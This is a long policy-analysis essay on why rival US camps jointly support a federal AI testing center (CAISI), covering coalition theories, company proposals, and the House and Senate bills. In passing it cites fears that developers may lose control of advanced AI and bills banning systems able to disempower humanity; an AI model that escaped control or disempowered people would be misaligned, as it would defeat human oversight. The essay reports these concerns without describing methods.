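The center's budget matters more than it first appears, because the compulsory test would lapse if Congress didn't pay for enough testers. OpenAI asks for that money, but its plan would also displace state laws on the same frontier risks. The Institute for Security and Technology objects to displacing those laws so early, and points out that even cyber, chemical and biological capabilities lack agreed methods of evaluation.

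Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) argues that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. Developers would hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment, and a government testing function might later supplement or replace these evaluators. Under one option, if an evaluator found that a model still posed a significant risk of catastrophe with its safeguards in place, a government agency could seek a fine, stop the developer from releasing further models or, in an extreme case, restrict a model already in use.

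That option is close to a trigger, although the agency would still choose whether to act. Anthropic also suggests ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to go to court or preventing it from acting on its own assessment of risk without an evaluator's finding. Anthropic says Congress should leave state law alone unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework.

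Both plans serve their sponsors to some extent. OpenAI would gain one set of national rules and keep control of its releases. Anthropic would accept more control over itself, but the rules it proposes would also bind its largest competitors. Neither company loses anything by making a proposal that Congress ignores, so their lobbying on actual bills is better evidence of what they want.

### Beliefs by camp

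The table below sorts the supporters' beliefs into the Advocacy Coalition Framework's three levels. Few organisations state their general values, so the deep core column is inferred from their arguments. Not every member of a camp would accept every entry.

| Camp | Deep core | Policy core | Secondary beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-focused | Avoiding an irreversible disaster matters more than having new technology sooner | Developers may lose control of advanced AI, and government must be able to stop them | **Fund public testing**; license models or ban superintelligence |
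| Innovation-first | People should be free to build, and progress is the main source of welfare | Hasty rules are a greater threat than most models, and Congress should govern development | **Fund public testing**; keep it voluntary or without power to block; require little disclosure |
| Accountability | Powerful companies should answer to the people they affect | AI already harms people, and only enforceable law will restrain companies | **Fund public testing**; require audits and impact assessments; keep state laws |
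| National-security | The state must protect its citizens and stay ahead of hostile powers | Frontier AI is a strategic capability that government must understand | **Fund public testing**; use classified expertise; control chip exports |

ITIF shows how two camps can agree only in the last column. The think tank rejected the superintelligence ban, calling AI's benefits "already tangible" and many of its most dire risks speculative, yet it asked Congress to strengthen testing. Sanders and Casar take the opposite view of the danger. Their bill would ban any system able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", even if it fell short of human performance in other areas.

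Members of one camp can also disagree about secondary beliefs, as Sabatier's hierarchy of beliefs predicts. Sanders and ControlAI both want to prohibit superintelligence, but only Sanders supports halting the construction of data centers. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* rejects a domestic ban on them because it would not stop superintelligence and would weaken only the United States.

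Support for testing is not secondary for everyone, however. Someone who objects to any federal role in software, or who believes that voluntary programs mainly protect companies from law, might have to give up a policy core belief to accept the center. The four rows describe each camp's supporters of public testing, and people with these objections are among the dissenters.

### A coalition, a bargain or an alliance of convenience?

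The letters are evidence that groups with very different purposes are coordinating. ARI led or helped to lead at least five such letters to Congress from April 2024 to April 2026. At least eleven of the 26 organisations that signed in 2026 had also signed in October 2024, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Public Knowledge and SIIA. But the coalition is loose, as about 55 of the 66 signers from 2024 did not sign in 2026. Some may have cared more about a statute than a budget. ITI, for instance, did not sign the 2026 letter, but the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* lists it as a supporter of the new codification bill.

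ITI and ARI led the October 2024 letter, but they do not always cooperate on other matters, as a single coalition would. In September 2025 ITI (2025) warned Congress that proposals to track AI chips and impose "new and burdensome restrictions" on their export could weaken the spread of American technology. ARI wants more enforcement of chip export controls. MacKenzie reported in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* that ARI had lobbied for more money for the bureau that enforces them, and Carson welcomed the increase as a way to clamp down on chip smuggling.

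Funding ties are also weak evidence of a single coalition. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards. Transformer, an AI policy publication, discloses that its main funder is the philanthropy Coefficient Giving. Both ties are between people who already favour more government attention to AI risk. A donor who funded testing campaigns in rival camps would be better evidence.

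The draft Great American AI Act is the closest the camps have come to a negotiated agreement. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had long wanted to displace state AI laws and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Representative Lori Trahan, who supports stronger oversight, joined him after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes their bargain. Trahan would accept a three-year preemption of state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, and in exchange Obernolte would accept a stronger testing center, located outside NIST and funded at $100 million a year. The center would also license independent auditors and write the rules for them.

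Both legislators made concessions, as the theory requires, but their allies did not accept the deal. Bullock, who works on AI safety, called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far but advised against passing it, because courts would probably read its preemption clause too broadly. He thought most safety advocates and some other opponents, such as child safety groups, would support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly preempted only the state safety laws it replaced. Transformer reported that the clause was too broad for most Democrats and left the draft almost no chance of passing in that Congress. The sponsors then tried to pass parts of the draft separately.

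The bill to codify the center did not depend on this bargain. A committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026 without having to settle the argument about state law. Support for the center also predates the draft by two years, so the bargain can't have created that support.

The supporters seem best described as an alliance of convenience, because they have disagreed each time a binding rule came up. In August 2024 the rule was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required documentation and review of the largest models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that much of the technology industry fought the bill and that OpenAI lobbied against it. Anthropic first opposed it, then told the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The governor vetoed it. Yet in October OpenAI and Anthropic signed the same letter asking Congress for a testing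 body. The supporters disagreed again over export controls in 2025, and over preemption and a superintelligence ban in 2026.

Reactions to the attack on Hugging Face followed the same pattern. Sanders cited it in support of a ban, while Obernolte told a House hearing that it "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", according to FedScoop. The attack strengthened the case for testing, but the two men still disagreed on whether government should stop a model.

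So far, there is little sign that any camp gave up a core demand to win another's support for testing. A group that accepts a voluntary body but keeps asking for a law has not made such a concession. This conclusion is provisional, because the sides shifted across these disputes. Anthropic, for example, was ambivalent about a fairly narrow state bill in 2024 and proposed a power to block models in 2026. Research on young policy subsystems also suggests that some organisations may still be working out what they believe.

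### The dissenters

Some critics think AI companies have captured the testing bodies. The AI Now Institute argues that most work on AI safety has been voluntary and led by industry. It cites the US and UK institutes' work on testing standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The research organisation Data & Society warned in *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) against "formalizing collaboration with the very companies being evaluated". It noted that a proposed government working group reportedly had seats for industry but none for independent researchers, labor or the communities that AI affects. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* adds that outside auditors need data and computing power that private companies largely control, and that real enforcement is hard if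 the only qualified experts work for those companies.

Testing bodies do depend on developers, who can refuse to hand over their models. But AI Now's examples show only that developers helped design tests, not that they changed the results. The center's hiring doesn't settle whether industry controls it either. Transformer reported that the center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI, which might make him sympathetic to developers or harder for them to mislead. It also reported that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the center's director, partly because of hostility towards Anthropic. His removal is evidence of political control more than of industry control.

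The center's officials began reporting informally to a White House office in autumn 2026. Some critics then feared that the administration might alter or mute findings to please technology companies, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Others thought the move might bring the center more prominence and money.

The opposite suspicion is that a testing body is regulation in disguise. Open attacks of this kind on the US center are hard to find, but its supporters demand limits that reflect the same worry. The House codification bill would prohibit the center from regulating, making rules or enforcing them, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. OpenAI rejects a "single institutional gatekeeper". Dean Ball, who co-wrote the voluntary testing proposal *Kicking the Tires*, wants a civilian agency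 to do the testing mostly in the open. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes him as saying that this is how to make sure testing "does not become a licensing regime".

People who worry that a testing body will gain other powers are right about what some of their allies want. Bullock wants the federal government to build technical expertise now because it may need to regulate AI seriously within ten years, and possibly within two. The draft Great American AI Act would have given the center power to make rules. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, describes the center as part of a federal system that would replace state rules on training, evaluation and release. A testing body could therefore gain other powers, but only if Congress voted for them.

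Keeping the center weak has not protected developers from sudden intervention, either. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from public use. The center seems to have tested Fable days earlier, but Transformer found that the center's evaluations had little influence on the decision. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* concluded that a government willing to block a model for its hacking ability could also prohibit companies from fully automating AI development, a prospect that would alarm many innovation-first readers.

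Accountability groups complain instead that the testing bodies neglect harms people already suffer. Data & Society argues that laboratory tests of a few "frontier" models cover only one stage in a long process. Audits, impact assessments and privacy law would address how companies and public agencies use AI on real people. The organisation also cites the center's own research, which called monitoring after release "a crucial practice". A biology test of whether a model would help someone make a weapon can't show whether an employer's software rejects qualified applicants because of their race.

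Data & Society wants government testing to be one part of a wider system, so it would see more money for the center as a loss only if this took money or attention away from something else. AI Now fears that this has already happened. It argues that concern about human extinction has often drawn politicians away from enforcing existing law against companies. Its co-directors, Kak and Myers West, made a similar charge about the Senate's nine "insight forums" on AI, which they called a "stalling tactic" and "no substitute for enforceable law". The forums ended without a law, which is consistent with the charge, but Congress might have failed to pass one anyway.

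ControlAI, on the risk-focused side, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that policies which don't directly target superintelligence "will predictably fail" to address the worst dangers, which it thinks need a prohibition. AI Now thinks fears of such dangers have crowded out attention to present harms. A larger testing budget would satisfy neither group, however well the center spent it.

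## Why do opponents agree on measurement when they agree on little else?

An alliance of convenience needs a policy that all its members can accept. The Advocacy Coalition Framework doesn't explain why testing has suited the AI camps so well, but several other theories do. Most of them come from work on subjects far from AI, such as criminal sentencing, dams and a zoology museum.

### Agreeing on a result without agreeing on the reason

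The legal scholar Cass Sunstein studied how judges with opposed moral views manage to decide cases together. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he described "incompletely theorized agreements," in which people agree on a result and a narrow reason for it but leave the deeper principle unsettled. For example, one person wants to protect endangered species out of a duty to nature, while another hopes that an obscure plant will yield a medicine, and both can support the same law. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he added that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

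His example of the US Sentencing Commission resembles AI testing. Some people wanted its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had data linking small differences in punishment to the amount of crime. The commissioners gave up on both theories and based their guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences. They could agree on an average because it was a fact about what courts had done, whereas a ranking would have required a shared idea of justice.

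In this kind of agreement, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", as Sunstein put it, because nobody has rejected their larger beliefs and they may win next time. Voluntary testing likewise leaves both sides of the licensing dispute with their larger beliefs intact and a chance to win later.

Legislators also make the reverse kind of agreement, agreeing on a general phrase but not on what it requires. According to Sunstein, Congress could often create large regulatory agencies only because its members agreed on words such as "feasible" or "reasonable" and left others to work out the details. Support for AI testing has elements of both kinds. A request for $47.7 million is specific, but under a general request for "trusted and impartial" measurement, the testers must choose which dangers to look for and how bad a result must be to count as alarming. Supporters could come to disagree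 about those choices without any change in the law.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to the division in AI policy between scholars who study the harm AI already does and those who worry about much more capable future systems. They proposed that the two groups work together wherever a practical problem was urgent and the underlying dispute was unlikely to end soon. They pointed to the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s, whose agreement on concrete goals helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, had a public quarrel in 2003 that reduced their field to a caricature. Stix and Maas chose these cases to illustrate the value of cooperation, so the cases can't show how often it succeeds.

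Although the projects they suggested did not include public testing bodies, their example of an agreement specific enough to be useful was a certification scheme with named safety tests. Their example of a useless one was a statement that developers should ensure "responsible AI development".

Stix and Maas also saw that such agreements can be brittle. People who have never discussed their reasons don't know which future question will divide them. Two groups that rush to support one policy may also never have the conversation that would have led both to prefer another. Groups that meet only to write funding letters for NIST, for instance, have no need to discuss when government should stop a model. Stix and Maas were writing about people who all wanted AI policy to protect the public. People who fear regulation more than AI are less likely partners, yet some have signed the letters, which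 suggests that the idea extends further than originally proposed, at least for requests that commit the signers to little.

### One result with several uses

Sunstein's theory is mostly about reaching a decision. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied how people with different aims keep working together for decades. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989) examines the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, from 1907 to 1939. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to learn how the environment affects where species live and how they evolve. Few of the people he depended on cared about his theories. They included amateur collectors who enjoyed camping, trappers who wanted money and a wealthy patron, Annie Alexander, who wanted to preserve a record of California's animals.

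Grinnell gave the collectors strict instructions for preserving an animal and recording where and when they had caught it. The instructions covered how to do the work but not why, so an amateur with no knowledge of evolution could supply data that a biologist could use. Star and Griesemer called the specimens, forms and maps "boundary objects", because different groups could use each one in their own way and still recognise it as the same thing. For example, the collectors' and biologists' maps of California had the same outline, but the collectors' maps showed trails and campsites and the biologists' showed ecological zones.

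A report on an AI model could serve the same purpose. The developer might use it to repair a safeguard, a security official to prepare for cyberattacks, and a campaigner to argue for a law. They would have to agree on how the testers obtained the result, but not on what government should do about it. AI testers still lack the agreed methods that Grinnell's collectors had. Grinnell also had to keep his instructions simple, because volunteers would have found a longer form too much trouble. The US center has a similar problem with developers, who can withdraw their models if it asks for too much.

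In a later essay, *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star complained that people often apply the term "boundary object" to anything that different groups interpret differently, and forget the shared working arrangements. The phrase "AI safety" would fit that loose usage, but a standard test report that several groups use in their work would come much closer to what she and Griesemer meant.

### Numbers and distrust

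The historian Theodore Porter traced the demand for measurement to distrust. Restating the argument of his book *Trust in Numbers*, he wrote in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) that experts bind themselves to strict numerical rules mainly when outsiders won't accept their judgment. American accountants resisted such rules in the 1920s and 1930s. Their leaders argued that bare figures often mislead and that the public was better off relying on a professional's interpretation. The accountants largely lost to government regulators, who wanted standard categories.

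His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps' figures on its authority, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. From 1936, Congress could authorize a flood-control project only if the Corps found that its benefits exceeded its costs. Electricity companies and railroads, which disliked competition from public dams and canals, then began to attack the figures. At congressional hearings, they made the Corps explain how it had estimated future freight and what interest rates it had assumed. They rarely stopped a project, but they made it hard for the engineers to defend decisions based on their own discretion.

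The Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, the Corps for flood control and the Bureau for irrigation. A presidential directive said that the balance between the two benefits should decide which agency got the project, but each agency calculated the benefits by its own method, and the answers conflicted. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the public fight lasted more than a decade. Officials eventually concluded that they needed uniform methods and hired economists to apply them. *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (Porter, 2007) presents standard rules of calculation as a practical response to political constraint.

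Both agencies on the Kings River agreed that measurement should settle the matter, and then they fought over the measurement. The same could happen to AI testing if the results began to decide something important. Porter also helps explain why supporters want testers who cannot issue rules. He observed that people let economists calculate costs and benefits near the centre of government because they assume economists follow a method without making choices of their own. Someone who distrusts a regulator may accept a tester for the same reason. The assumption is partly false for AI testers, who have to choose their tasks and decide how hard to try to make a model succeed.

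### Profit and principle

Bruce Yandle began his career believing that regulators imposed wasteful rules because they didn't understand economics. After he started reviewing proposed rules for the federal government in 1976, he found that many regulators understood it well and that some companies feared losing the costly rules that bound them. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this with the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support the laws because they disapprove of drinking, which gives the laws a respectable argument, and bootleggers support them because they profit from selling illegal liquor while the bars are shut.

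Yandle later called this a "perhaps novel but crude theory" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. The Cato Institute's *Bootleggers, Baptists and Recent Experience* makes the stronger claim that a regulation needs both kinds of supporter to appear and last.

In AI policy, the Baptists would be the campaigners who want to prevent harm, and the bootleggers would be the companies that expect to profit from testing. A large developer could gain from compulsory tests that its smaller rivals found expensive. Voluntary tests protect it less, because rivals can decline them. For now, companies have more to gain from benefits a testing body might bring later, such as a government's endorsement of their products abroad or a federal law that overrides state rules.

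Another part of Yandle's article may fit voluntary testing better. He asked what a reformer could change without upsetting the groups that benefit from existing rules. His best candidate was reducing paperwork, which could help regulators and companies without making anyone worse off. Voluntary testing is similar because few organised groups lose by it. But Yandle also wrote that new information upsets political bargains, since people may discover that a rule benefits them less than they thought. A testing body exists to produce new information, so it could break up the alliance that supports it.

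Companies can also influence oversight after it begins. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways in which companies, or officials sympathetic to them, can shift AI policy in industry's favour. These include lobbying, private meetings, people moving between government and company jobs, and "ethics washing", in which a company presents itself as a guardian of safety but does little to protect it. They then searched 100 news articles for these practices, with two researchers reading each article, and counted 249 instances.

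The count is a poor guide to how common the practices are. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 came from Reuters coverage around three AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles but 3 percent of the Reuters ones. The team selected Reuters stories by words in their headlines, including the names of AI companies. Before discussing their differences, the two readers chose exactly the same practices for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

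Evidence that companies changed a particular decision would be more informative. Birhane and colleagues cite research on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which officials drafted with industry taking part. Successive drafts weakened the code until its human rights protections became optional. They also cite two studies from 2024, one based on freedom-of-information requests and the other on interviews with policy experts, that identified ways companies can set the agenda and manage what officials learn. A developer could manage what a testing body learns, without lobbying anyone, by choosing which version of a model to hand over and when.

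Company influence gives some people reason both to support public testing and to distrust it. Birhane and colleagues describe how a few companies control the data, computing power and expertise that critical research on AI needs. A public body with its own staff and machines would depend on them less, although it would still need permission to examine an unreleased model. Organizations can also support testing while campaigning against other rules. a16z, for example, helped set up a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies.

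### Legislators and blame

Legislators have their own reasons to agree on measurement. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than winning credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore try to keep choices that could bring blame off the agenda, pass them to others or join whichever side is winning.

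Legislators can be blamed whichever way they vote on licensing AI models. If they vote for it, opponents can accuse them of delaying a medical advance, and if they vote against it, they may have to explain themselves after a cyberattack. Paying experts to test models lets them say they acted without choosing between these risks. This would explain why a testing body appeals to legislators who have no strong view about AI, but it explains much less about why the advocacy groups and companies that wrote to them support one.

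But blame avoidance does not always favour weak testers. Weaver observed that politicians sometimes give up discretion altogether, even when they could use it to win credit. A trigger would let them do this, because no legislator would have to vote against a particular company.

Politicians are also careful about whom they allow to investigate. *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries* summarizes research suggesting that the pattern of blame after a crisis helps predict whether a government will appoint an inquiry, since an independent one is a risk to anyone who may have been at fault. A testing body is a smaller risk to ministers while its reports concern only the companies, but after a disaster those reports might show that the government had been warned.

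### A bet that both sides accept

Opponents may also agree on a test because each expects the result to embarrass the other. Nobody has measured what the camps stand to gain or lose.

Suppose a testing body will report either that it found danger or that it found none, and that each camp loses whatever the other gains. If it finds danger, the worried camp gains 10, because the finding strengthens the case for the laws it wants. If it finds none, the sceptical camp gains only 3, because a clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

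A test that finds danger gives the worried camp a payoff of 10 and the sceptics −10. A test that finds no danger gives the worried camp −3 and the sceptics 3. The worried camp puts the chance of a danger finding at 0.8, so it expects to gain 10 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 7.4. The sceptics put the chance at 0.1, so they expect to gain 3 × 0.9 − 10 × 0.1 = 1.7. Both camps therefore want the test, even though their payoffs sum to zero whatever it finds.

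If the worried camp's estimate is p, it expects to gain 10p − 3(1 − p) = 13p − 3, which is positive when p is above 3/13, or about 0.23. If the sceptics' estimate is q, they expect to gain 3(1 − q) − 10q = 3 − 13q, which is positive when q is below 3/13. Both camps therefore favour the test exactly when p is above 3/13 and q is below it.

The size of the disagreement matters less than where the two estimates fall. With estimates of 0.25 and 0.20, both camps would want the test. With estimates of 0.9 and 0.3, which are much further apart, the sceptics would refuse it. The two expected gains add up to 13(p − q), which is 9.1 in the original example, so the apparent profit comes entirely from the disagreement and would disappear if the camps came to agree on the odds.

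The next table changes one or two things at a time and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| Situation | Worried camp expects | Sceptics expect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original example | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Findings raise the sceptics' estimate to 0.3 | 7.4 | −0.9 |
| Clean results lower the worried camp's estimate to 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.7 |
| A trigger raises the stake on a danger finding from 10 to 40 | 31.4 | −1.3 |
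| The same trigger, with the stake on a clean result raised from 3 to 5 | 31.0 | 0.5 |
| The sceptics' estimate is 0.3, but half of all danger findings stay secret | 3.4 | 0.6 |

Sceptics who accepted a voluntary test could thus turn against it if earlier findings persuaded them that the next one would be bad, or if a trigger made the loss from a bad finding too large. If they put the chance of a bad finding at 0.1, they would tolerate a loss of up to 27. Raising the loss from failing and the reward for passing in the same proportion would not change anyone's mind, so a trigger drives sceptics away only if it raises the loss by a larger proportion than the reward. A law that freed developers from state rules once their models passed might keep the sceptics' support.

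The last row shows why the sceptics might try to control the results instead of abolishing the tests. If they could keep half of the danger findings secret, they would go back to favouring testing. The worried camp would also favour it, because it would still expect enough bad news to get out. The calculation assumes that a secret finding doesn't hurt the sceptics, but in practice people might take silence as a bad sign.

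The bet has weaknesses as an account of AI politics. It requires the camps to disagree about what tests will find. If they differ mainly over forecasts, as the optimists and pessimists in Koçak and colleagues' study did, they have little to bet on when testers examine a current model. The camps are also betting on what the testers will report, which may differ from the truth. Someone who is 80 percent sure that a model is dangerous, but thinks the test has only a 25 percent chance of catching the danger, expects a 20 percent chance that the testers will report it and would rather not have the test. Many people in the national-security camp aren't betting at all, because they want to know what a model can do whatever the result.

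### The record of 2025 and 2026

These explanations mostly concern different people, so several could be right at once. But they lead to different predictions about when support for testing will grow or collapse.

| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Incompletely theorized agreement | Support survives quarrels over principle but splits when testers must define vague terms | Supporters demand a shared theory of AI risk before they will cooperate |
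| Boundary objects | Groups leave when they can no longer use the results, even if they like the findings | Groups stay although they never see a result |
| Distrust | Rivals attack the methods and demand fixed rules as results gain consequences | Officials under attack rely on their own judgment and nobody asks for figures |
| Bootleggers and Baptists | Companies back stricter testing when it burdens rivals or removes other rules | Companies back it when it only costs them money |
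| Blame avoidance | Legislators back testing more after a scare but avoid choosing whether to stop a model | Legislators seek votes on stopping particular models |
| A bet | Sceptics withdraw, or try to control results, after alarming findings or a trigger | Sceptics become convinced of danger and still want open testing |

The reaction to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits blame avoidance better than the bet. Under the bet, an alarming event should have made sceptics warier of tests, but Obernolte and ITIF both kept supporting public testing. The bet could still explain their support if they expect most tests to support their view, or if they saw the attack as one company's failure. But legislators did not try to pass all the blame to the testers, since the House codification bill would not let the center stop a model.

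Sceptics have been more willing to accept strong testing when they would get something in return. OpenAI's plan and the draft that Obernolte negotiated with Trahan both paired stronger testing with preemption of state laws. They resemble the betting table's row where the stake on a clean result also rises, except that developers would escape the state laws whether or not their models passed. Yandle's theory also explains both proposals, since relief from state law is valuable to companies whatever they expect the tests to find.

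Yandle's theory explains less well why Anthropic proposed a government power to restrict models and OpenAI did not. Both companies would bear the cost of testing, and both have large rivals. The theory could not have predicted which company would choose which rule, though one can argue afterwards that each chose the rule that suited its business.

The removal of the center's director, Collin Burns, showed that political control of the center had increased, and its public reports had stopped by November. Under the bet, sceptics would be expected to act this way once they began to expect bad news. But there is no evidence that the people responsible had changed their estimate of the danger, and hostility to Anthropic, Burns's former employer, is a simpler explanation for his removal.

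Porter's theory was partly tested when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials seem to have relied more on their own discretion than on the center's evaluations, and senators criticized the administration for improvising. Similar pressure pushed the Corps of Engineers towards fixed rules, but that change took decades and required a law that attached consequences to the numbers.

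Sunstein's theory has held up so far, since the funding letters continued through disputes over export controls and preemption. That was a fairly easy test, because the alliance has not yet had to define a dangerous result. We could learn more about boundary objects from the next funding letter. If the accountability groups sign it while the center's findings remain secret, seeing the results mattered less to them than Star and Griesemer's account suggests.

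## What does shared support keep out of a testing body's mandate?

People who want AI testing for different reasons still have to agree on what the testers may do. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that many American agencies work badly because people who never wanted them helped to design them. A bill has to get through committees, both chambers and usually the president, so its supporters need votes from opponents and half-hearted allies. In return, those people ask for divided authority, slow procedures or easy ways to challenge a decision. Because opponents may run the agency after the next election, the supporters also write detailed instructions that protect it from future managers but make it rigid.

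One of Moe's cases was workplace safety. Unions wanted the Labor Department to set and enforce the rules, and business groups wanted to keep that power away from it. The law Congress passed in 1970 let the department set standards and carry out inspections, but gave research to a separate institute and appeals to an independent commission.

Moe was writing about regulators, which can impose costs on companies. A testing body can't, and few people openly oppose one, but its supporters have reason to be wary of each other. If his argument extends to them, a developer will accept tests but want a promise that nobody can use its disclosures against it. A legislator who fears licensing will want the statute to rule it out. A campaigner who wants licensing has little to bargain with, because they would still prefer a weak body to none. The mandate would then contain mostly provisions that no important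 supporter objects to.

A mandate could be narrow for reasons other than the need to keep rival camps' support. The science of testing is young, money is short, and a cautious drafter might choose modest terms without any pressure. Knowing who wanted each limit and who tried to remove it would help identify the cause.

### Four versions of the mandate

The Commerce Department gave the AI Safety Institute a broad range of subjects when it announced the institute in November 2023. The institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and would give researchers places to test for new risks and address known harms. It had no power to compel anyone. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results, but that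 duty was not part of the institute's mandate, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The June 2025 announcement that renamed the institute CAISI kept its voluntary agreements but narrowed the subjects it would cover. The center was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to compare American models with those of foreign adversaries. It was also to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, a task no neutral laboratory would have.

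Two bills would write the center into law. Young and Cantwell introduced the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S.3952, with two other senators in February. The House bill is H.R. 9363, and in June the House Science Committee took up the text in its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

| | 2023 institute | 2025 CAISI | Senate bill | House bill |
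|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of US models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Enforcement | None | None | No new power | None, and governments may not regulate a company with information it shared |
| Main subjects | Safety, security, AI-generated content, known harms | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models | Security, reliability, AI-generated content, weapons risks | National and economic security, including cyber and weapons risks; foreign models |
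| Staff | No limit set | No limit set | Extends NIST's special hiring power through 2035 | At most 15 experts on special pay |
| "Safety" | In the name | Removed from the name | Absent from the center's mission and functions | Absent |
| End date | None | None | None for the center | Five years after enactment |

The Senate bill lists 17 functions, including detecting AI-generated images, examining weak points in the supply of computer chips, studying how government might use AI against fraud, and listing occupations that need more training. This range gives many groups something to like, but it would also spread a small staff thinly. The House bill lists fewer functions and imposes more restrictions.

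The strictest limit is on how governments can use information. Under the House bill, no federal, state, local or tribal government could use anything a company shared with the center to regulate the company's related activity. If a developer told the center that its model could plan a break-in at a power station, for example, a state regulator could not rely on that disclosure to order a repair. It is unclear whether the bill also protects a score that the center produced itself by testing a model the developer had lent it. If it does, Congress would have to amend the law before the result of a voluntary test could trigger regulatory action. A developer might even share an awkward fact with the center to make it harder for a regulator to use, though a court would have to decide whether the regulator could still use the fact if it had learned it elsewhere.

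Under the Senate bill, only the company and the center may see information that the company deems confidential. Other agencies could receive aggregated information with the identifying details removed, which is of little use to a security official who needs to know which model is dangerous. The House bill is better suited to early warning because it would let the center's director send assessments and recommendations directly to the National Security Council. The two bills therefore protect developers from different people, and only the House bill clearly lets the center inform the officials the national-security camp wants to reach.

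The cap of 15 staff applies only to technical experts hired outside the normal civil service rules, whom the center could pay up to the vice president's salary. The Commerce Secretary could hire as many ordinary employees as the budget allowed. But the cap would still limit the center's most difficult hiring, because these experts are the people it would otherwise lose to AI companies.

The House bill would authorize money through the end of fiscal year 2032, in September, but a center created in late 2026 would expire in late 2031. To keep it, supporters would have to return to Congress within five years and renegotiate the bargain. Moe would expect opponents to welcome such a deadline, although some supporters might also want a chance to add powers.

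### What happened to the word "safety"

H.R. 8516, an earlier House bill from 2026, would have created a center to keep the United States ahead in evaluating the "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" of AI systems, according to the text at Bill Sponsor. The corresponding clause of H.R. 9363 refers only to evaluating AI systems. H.R. 9363 would also name the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the initials CAISI but replaces "standards" with "security".

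By 2025, the word "safety" had opponents. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute that year, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The word "security" still suited both him and risk-focused groups that worry about weapons and cyberattacks.

Much of the substance survived the change of vocabulary. The House bill covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as attempts to get around a model's safeguards, all of which the old institute would have called safety. The greater loss is that the new mandate does not name the old one's other concern, the known harms of 2023, which include the discrimination and consumer abuses that concern the accountability camp. The House bill would allow work on these harms, since the director could assess "any relevant artificial intelligence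 system", but a director with a small budget and a list of security duties would have to choose to do it.

### The June 2026 markup

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363 on 18 June 2026 with Babin, Democratic Representative Valerie Foushee and two other members. One week later, it was one of ten AI bills on the agenda at the Science Committee's markup, the meeting where members amend bills and vote on them. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, called the bill "critical legislation" in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026), and the committee passed it 29–0.

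Funding was the most visible difficulty. Obernolte called the bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" but withdrew his amendment to raise it to $100 million. He also withdrew an amendment that would have let the center hire as many technical experts as its work required. According to Roll Call, he expected to have a better idea of the right amount when the bill was ready for the House floor.

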